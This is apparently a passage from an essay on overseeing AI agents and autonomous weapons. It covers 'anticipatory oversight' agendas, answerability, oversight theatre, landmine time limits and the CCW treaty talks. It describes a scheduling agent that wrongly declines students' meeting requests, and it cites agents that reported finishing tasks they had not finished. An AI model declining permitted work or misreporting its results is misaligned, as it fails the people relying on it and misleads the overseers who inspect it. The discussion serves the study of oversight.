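Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason: the slot is taken, the person is unfamiliar or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the calendar, so most of the refusals go to students who want supervision. No single refusal looks wrong, but by following its user's proximal reasons each time, the agent has neglected a distal one, her duty to supervise students, which she takes very seriously.

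A human assistant would probably have picked up that students matter, and she could have checked by asking the assistant. Baum and colleagues point out that an agent has had no professional upbringing to teach it such things, and that talking to it may not change how it behaves. They propose "anticipatory oversight", in which she writes down the relevant reasons beforehand in a "normative agenda" and revises it based on what the agent does. The agenda has four kinds of content. The examples in the table are invented.

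| Content | What it specifies | Secretary agent | Munition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purposes | What to pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Answer messages promptly, but put students first | Stop the convoy, but spare civilians first |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the system may and may not do | Never forward an unpublished manuscript | Strike only military trucks, only in this area |
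| Considerations | Values and norms for cases that the rules do not settle | Students depend on her more than journalists do | A lost truck matters less than a family in a farmhouse |
| Escalation triggers | When to hand the decision back to a person | Ask before declining a third student in one week | Ask if the label is uncertain, and break off if nobody answers |

The work then proceeds in a cycle. She specifies the agenda, perhaps testing a draft on a simulated agent, and the agent runs. She inspects what it did, with help from people it affected, and revises the agenda before the next run. In the example, she learns from the week's refusals about a commitment she had never thought to write down. Baum and colleagues do not expect her to arrive at a final version, because new facts can always defeat a sensible rule. For instance, the agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests,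 but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator.

This cycle suits systems whose individual mistakes do little harm. A student who misses one meeting can have another, and the missed meeting helps improve the agenda. A munition's first mistake may kill a busload of people, so an army would have to do most of its inspecting in tests and simulations before the first launch.

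Inspection also depends on accurate records. Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents, some of which reported finishing a task when the computer's state showed they had not. An inspector therefore needs records that the agent does not write itself. Given such problems, Baum and colleagues accept that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if effective oversight requires an agenda that the agent can follow and people can inspect and revise, and current technology cannot provide one.

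### Whose failure it is

Baum and colleagues call the person who sets the agenda the principal and the company that supplies the agent the provider. They describe four ways this arrangement can fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Whose failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | The agenda omits something that the principal's role requires | The principal's |
| Translation | The system cannot take up the agenda in a usable form | The provider's |
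| Compliance | The agent does not act on the agenda | The provider's |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the agent's behaviour with the agenda | The principal's if she was careless, or the provider's if the system's records make the comparison impossible |

The neglect of students is a failure of specification if she never mentioned them, but a failure of compliance if she wrote that students come first and the agent declined them anyway. The refusals look the same in both cases, and only the agenda shows which failure occurred.

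Suppose her agenda was adequate and she inspected the agent's work carefully, but a confidential draft still leaked through a kind of exchange nobody had foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer to the collaborator whose work it was. They call this "strict moral answerability", an idea from co-author Maximilian Kiener. Like strict liability, it does not depend on fault, but she owes an account rather than compensation. She might justify what happened by showing that nothing was done wrong, or excuse it by showing that something was wrong but that it would be unfair to blame her. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

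The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and that nobody has that opportunity with a harm they could not foresee. Kiener replies that the opportunity came earlier. Someone who could not have stopped a particular leak could still have taken precautions against leaks in general, which is a way of responding to the reasons against them.

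The reply depends on how broadly we define the commander's role. If it covered every harm an agent could do, she would have to explain events unrelated to her job. Baum and colleagues avoid this by limiting strict answerability to harms her role required her to guard against. A commander's role clearly includes guarding against attacks on civilians, so she would be answerable for the strike on the bus even if she had done everything right.

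For the families, this narrows the apparent gap in answerability. According to Baum and colleagues, people's right to an answer does not lapse when a technical explanation is unavailable. Even if nobody can ever explain why the classifier labelled the bus a truck, the families could ask which precautions the commander took, why the commander thought these were enough, and what the commander will change.

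However, Baum and colleagues apply their account only to a single person who directs one or more agents. They leave out cases where several people share the oversight or where the principal is an institution, and the convoy case has both features. They do offer a starting point for extending the account, which is that answerability, like Chockler and Halpern's scores, is not a fixed total to divide up. A ministry therefore could not reduce its answerability to the families by pointing to the commander.

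### Luck and paperwork

Suppose the heads of two research groups write identical agendas. One head's students book meetings weeks ahead, so the agent rarely turns them away. The other's students ask at the last minute and go without supervision. Both heads made the same choice with the same information, but people may still call only the second agenda inadequate. This is a version of the problem of moral luck, in which people seem to deserve different judgements because of something they did not control.

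Baum and colleagues admit that their approach still leaves room for luck, which now lies in whether the agenda happened to cover the cases that came up rather than in whether the agent happened to behave well on one occasion. They reply that being answerable does not depend on how things turn out, and that someone who could not reasonably have anticipated the problem has an excuse. They add that taking on a role means accepting some luck.

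That protects the unlucky head of group from undeserved blame. In practice, though, only she faces an angry student, so who gets questioned still depends on luck. Regular inspection would help more than the theory does here, because inspectors would ask both of them the same questions, ideally before any student had suffered.

A more practical worry is that agendas, logs and inspection schedules could make a system look controlled when it isn't. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and cite research on how a human in the loop can legitimise decisions that person did not really control. They answer that their framework makes the pretence easier to spot, though they concede that it doesn't prevent it. Under the framework, a genuine agenda contains reasons instead of boxes to tick, a genuine inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions, and the principal stays answerable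 even if all the forms are in order.

An advance control directive has the same weakness. An officer could sign a contractor's long document without understanding it, and the signature would create a false impression of who was in control. The test behind tracking offers a partial check. An inspector could change something in the directive, such as the distance to keep from houses, and see whether the system behaves differently in simulation. If its behavior stays the same, the directive is not controlling the system.

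### Mines with a time limit

A time limit is cruder than an agenda, but it works even if nobody has written the reasons down well. The best-known example concerns landmines. In 1996, states amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. Amended Protocol II sets these limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance:

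- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must have a backup that makes it stop working, for example when its battery runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may therefore fail to destroy themselves on time, and up to 10 may still be able to kill someone after four months. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must meet the same standard unless they are in a marked area monitored by military personnel, with a fence or other means of keeping civilians out.

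The alternatives make sense for responsibility as well as safety. An army may leave a long-lasting mine only where it keeps watching; otherwise, the mine has to stop working. The protocol also makes each party to a conflict responsible for the mines it has used, and requires it to record where they are and deal with them after the fighting ends. The party keeps that duty even if the soldier who laid the mine left years ago.

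By including failure rates, the negotiators admitted that a time limit depends on a mechanism that can break. They also showed that it is possible to agree on numbers. But many states thought the protocol too weak, and in 1997 a large group of them agreed on a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines altogether.

### Limits on hours, area and targets

The ICRC has proposed similar limits for autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants states to restrict how long such a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, so that people can judge a specific attack. It also suggests that states use these weapons only where there are no civilians, and ensure that people can supervise them and switch them off in time.

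The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to allow others to attack only "military objectives by nature". These include tanks and military radars, but not civilian objects that an enemy has put to military use, such as a lorry borrowed from a farm to carry ammunition. The munition would probably pass both tests on paper, because it targets vehicles, even though people are inside them, and military trucks are military by nature. Only the restriction to places without civilians would have saved the passengers.

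The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If a weapon cannot do so, it must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time.

This links the two approaches, because the limit comes from the commander's plan. It prevents a munition from wandering into the next valley or circling until the following day. But the directive does not set a number of hours. If the commander intended the munition to search all morning, a strike at 11:40 was within the intended time, even if people knew little about the traffic by then. The rule does not address whether the commander's intentions were reasonable.

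### What the UN talks have produced

States have discussed such limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) said in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The group's December 2025 draft also covered the area and the number of engagements, and referred to a responsible chain of command.

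The group agreed its final set of "elements" in September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript from the preparations for that conference, the group's chair says the elements require control and human judgement to ensure that these weapons comply with the law. The elements also specify how people exercise that control and judgement, and require that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Other measures cover responsibility and accountability. The chair's summary does not mention a maximum duration in hours or area in square kilometres.

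States already disagree about what this means. Shortly before the group adopted the text, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. It also said that one paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". If the phrase also covers choosing targets, the commander's approval on the evening before would be enough. Austria, which wants a treaty, complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

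The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November, was to make the next decision. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, then suggested producing a draft by 2028 instead. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

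The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The states kept Peru's end date but dropped the commitment to a protocol.

Decisions under the CCW need consensus, so a few governments can block what most want. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98, but its figure includes states that are merely open to negotiating a binding instrument.

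Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that choose targets. Austria adds that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Russia answers that existing law applies in full, that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control, and that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United States prefers voluntary norms. China was less definite in September, supporting further development of rules and a mandate everyone could accept.

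Russia is right that existing law applies, since attacking a bus is no more lawful when software chooses the target. But that law sets no limit on how long a munition may search before someone checks the road again, so a commander who honestly thinks six hours is safe has no set figure to check that judgment against. A binding limit would give courts a definite rule to apply. If the limit were two hours, a state whose munition searched for six would have broken an obligation, and nobody would need to prove what the commander was thinking.

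A treaty would not bind states that stayed out of it, and those might well include the states that make most of these weapons. Supporters disagree mainly about how much that matters. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### A two-hour limit over the road

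Suppose a rule requires a munition to stop searching two hours after launch. The munition in the convoy case launches at 06:00, so it has to stop at 08:00 and does not attack the bus that passes at 11:40.

If there is a 1% chance each hour that civilians enter the area, as assumed earlier, the limit cuts the risk for the flight from 5.9% to 2.0%. The limit also makes it fairer to expect the operator to know what is on the road, and leaves less excuse for not checking. Finding out which buses run between 06:00 and 08:00 is manageable, but predicting a whole morning's traffic in a war may not be.

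But the army still wants to stop the convoy. If the trucks have not appeared by 08:00, the operator will probably launch another munition, and then a third at 10:00, which will be in the air at 11:40. If nobody looks at the road between launches, the risk over the three flights is again 5.9%, and the passengers still die. The only change is that the last human decision comes an hour and forty minutes before the strike instead of almost six hours. The limit helps because it creates new occasions to decide, so the rule should also require someone to use them, for example by checking the area before each launch.

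The starting point of a time limit also matters. The commander approved the strikes the evening before, so the information behind the plan may be half a day old when the first munition takes off. A limit that counts from the launch ignores this delay. Counting from the last check for civilians would fit the limit's purpose better, but it would be harder to enforce because a launch leaves clearer evidence than a check.

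The munition also has to stop reliably. If the mine standard applied, one munition in ten could keep going past its limit, far too many for a weapon that moves around looking for targets. Giving the munition only two hours of fuel would be more reliable than using a timer. The rule would also have to specify where the munition comes down, because it could still kill people if it fell armed onto a village at 08:00.

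A munition can travel far in two hours, so a time limit needs an area limit as well. Neither limit corrects the classifier, so the munition will mislabel a bus that passes at 07:10 just as it mislabeled the later one. The developer's work is still two years old, and if the ministry has hidden the test report, the commander knows no more about the errors with buses than before.
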